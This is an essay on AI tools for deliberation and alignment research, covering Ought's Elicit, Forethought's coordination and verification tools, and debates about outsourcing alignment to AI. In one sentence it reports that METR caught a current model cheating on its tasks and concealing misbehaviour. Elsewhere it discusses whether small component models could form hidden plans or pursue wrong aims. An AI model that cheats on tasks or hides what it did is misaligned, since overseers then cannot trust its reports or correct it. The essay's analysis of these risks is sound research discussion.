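Some alignment researchers think that even a tool that favours safety can do harm. Extra people can do some safety research in parallel, but other work has to happen in order, because finding the right question depends on answering an earlier one. Suppose there are ten such steps and each takes a year. If dangerous AI is 11 years away and a tool brings it forward by two years, researchers will complete only nine steps, however much other work they finish. The tool would have to shorten the steps by at least 10% for researchers to finish all ten in time, and by 20% to keep the original year to spare.

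These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Someone who enjoys building a tool can therefore easily conclude that it does more good than harm, especially since most of the supposed safety benefits are still in the future.

The objection applies much more to some tools than to others. A research assistant could clearly help AI companies. A mediator for families or councils has little to do with AI research, so it would affect the pace of AI mainly by adding to the excitement that attracts investors, which would speed it up, or by drawing talented people away from building more powerful models, which would slow it down. Forethought expects the net effect in such cases to be very small. For tools that could speed up AI noticeably, it recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool sooner with what people could have achieved in the time lost.

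The same reader worried that better reasoning could also help companies and armies that care less about unintended consequences. Ought answered that such groups would reason better with Elicit than without it, and that "in a sense, we're all less careful actors right now". It also planned to monitor use and prevent misuse. This is feasible for a service that one organisation runs, but not for a method that others can copy. The reader had pointed out that Elicit would be fairly easy to replicate.

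### An adviser that must be aligned first

An adviser able to guide humanity through the arrival of very powerful AI might itself have to be very powerful. In the public question session, a reader asked why, if giving advice is safe, developers couldn't build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most things, and only ask it for advice. Ought conceded that with AGI "there isn't much of a distinction between giving advice and taking actions". If a system can predict what Peter will do after each possible answer, it decides where Joan will live by choosing which answer to give.

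Ought argued that its system would be safer because separate models, each as small as possible, would do well-defined tasks, and they would not all be trained together on a single score. A small model that only has to detect whether a paragraph mentions a placebo has little capacity to form hidden plans. The reader replied that the parts might still have the wrong aims, and that the combined system might be extremely effective at something nobody wanted. Ought doubted that it could avoid training whole systems on their results, since much of machine learning's power comes from this, but thought that doing less of it would help. Most people who ask AI for advice today use one large model instead.

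Ought's other answer, which seems better, was that tools for reasoning could help people work out what to do before AGI. An adviser doesn't have to be trustworthy about everything to find a study or point out a contradiction, as long as people can check what it finds. But then the tools are useful only for a limited period and need to be ready early in it. Christiano, similarly, wanted experiments on factored evaluation to be working well at scale before AI was powerful enough to take part in them. The period when the tools are useful may be short, since METR has already caught a current model cheating on its tasks and concealing misbehaviour.

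People also have to trust an adviser. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this, someone from the fellowship's side replied that lack of trust might hold back some applications, and that tests for bias and manipulation would help. The reader answered that half the public would think any model was biased to the left and the other half to the right, even if it was perfectly fair, and suggested building a separate model and publishing all its training data. Neither remedy would convince someone who distrusts the people running the tests, so tools that show their sources and let users check them have an advantage.

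### Does this help with the hard part of alignment?

Wentworth, who doubted that splitting up problems would work, also doubts that most AI tools for alignment researchers will help with the difficult part of the work. He says programming an experiment takes him hours or days, but working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. If programming takes three days and choosing the experiment takes 30, a tool that makes programming ten times faster reduces the total from 33 days to 30.3. Just doubling the speed of choosing would reduce it to 18.

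Wentworth's complaint is partly an argument for better deliberation tools, because choosing an experiment is an open-ended task. He thinks tools could plausibly double researchers' progress on the hard problems or, optimistically, multiply it by five or ten. But he expects such tools only from people who have worked on those problems themselves, and he thinks most tool-builders haven't. He would start by having experts show on a screen what they normally keep in their heads, such as which constraint currently matters most.

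A more ambitious plan is to have AI do the alignment research. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that people who can't do intellectual work themselves usually fail when they delegate it. A commenter objected that this would imply Boeing can't design aeroplanes, since none of its chief executives could design one alone. Wentworth replied that delegation mostly works when the buyer could have done each part, when the product is standard, or when the real aim is to impress non-experts. Delegation failed for his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business and paid for a simple customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess.

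Another commenter pointed out that some results are easy to judge even when they are hard to produce. President Kennedy could commission a Moon landing without understanding rockets, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, because in his time there was no standard method of testing whether a medicine worked. Wentworth mostly agreed, and added that people can delegate more alignment research as they understand the problem better.

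Christiano had similarly concluded that, as far as he knew, institutions work only if they have experts they trust, can follow an expert's reasoning when someone explains it, or can watch the results. Alignment research currently offers too little of any of these, and so does advice about what to value.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes first automating work that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using a great deal of that work to make automating the more conceptual work safer. A researcher quoted in *A minimal viable product for alignment* thinks getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research directly, but sees many ways delegating it could fail. The proposal to start with checkable work assumes that progress there makes the rest easier to check. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did almost all the engineering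 for two papers that experts then rejected, which suggests that the checkable work may advance a long way without the rest. In that case, helping human researchers decide what is worth doing would become more valuable, because everything else would take little effort.

### When people lack the will or the time

A last objection is that leaders often know what they ought to do but don't do it. The reader who questioned Ought in 2022 said that important actors rarely seem to care enough about large risks, even ones such as pandemics that people can predict and plan for reasonably well. Ought replied only that it would study Elicit's effects and change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits.

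Forethought's tools for coordination offer a better reply, because a lack of will is sometimes really a lack of trust. Suppose that two AI companies can each race or slow down, and that one of them scores the results like this:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

If the other company scores them the same way, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. Explaining this to them won't help, because they already understand it. But suppose they agree to slow down, and software detects secret racing with probability p, after which the other company races too. Cheating then brings an average of 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p, which is less than 3 if p is greater than one half, so even fairly unreliable software would make the agreement hold.

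This works only if both companies prefer slowing down together to racing together. Forethought also warns that tools for coordination could help a small group take power from everyone else, let people make credible threats, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

Lack of time is a different problem. A minister with one afternoon to decide can't spend a week with a Socratic coach. For such people, Forethought suggests automated briefings, which would gather the facts before a decision. A briefing can make up for a shortage of hours or days, but it can't summarise research that hasn't been done yet.

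In 2026, prominent people asked for time more openly than before. An open letter in July and an essay in September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. None of these steps is a tool for deliberation. Amodei already says publicly that the field is moving too fast, so he doesn't seem to lack insight, and better advice alone would not let his company slow down without losing ground to competitors. The objection is therefore right about an important case. But Forethought wants negotiation and verification tools to help rivals agree on a pace and check that others keep to it, so such tools could help even where better advice would not.

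Delaying dangerous AI by a year might also do more good than any of these tools. If dangerous AI would arrive in 11 years and the safety work would take 12, the extra year would allow the work to be finished in time. In 2025, Forethought considered slowing AI development less promising than speeding up protective tools, because a slowdown provokes opposition and needs wide agreement, whereas anyone can start building a tool. That is still a good reason for a small organisation to build tools, but it is a weaker one for the head of a large AI company, who can slow his own company and press others to do the same.

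The two efforts also support each other. A trial of AI advisers like the one described earlier would need about two years, so an extra year or two would make the results more likely to arrive in time to matter.
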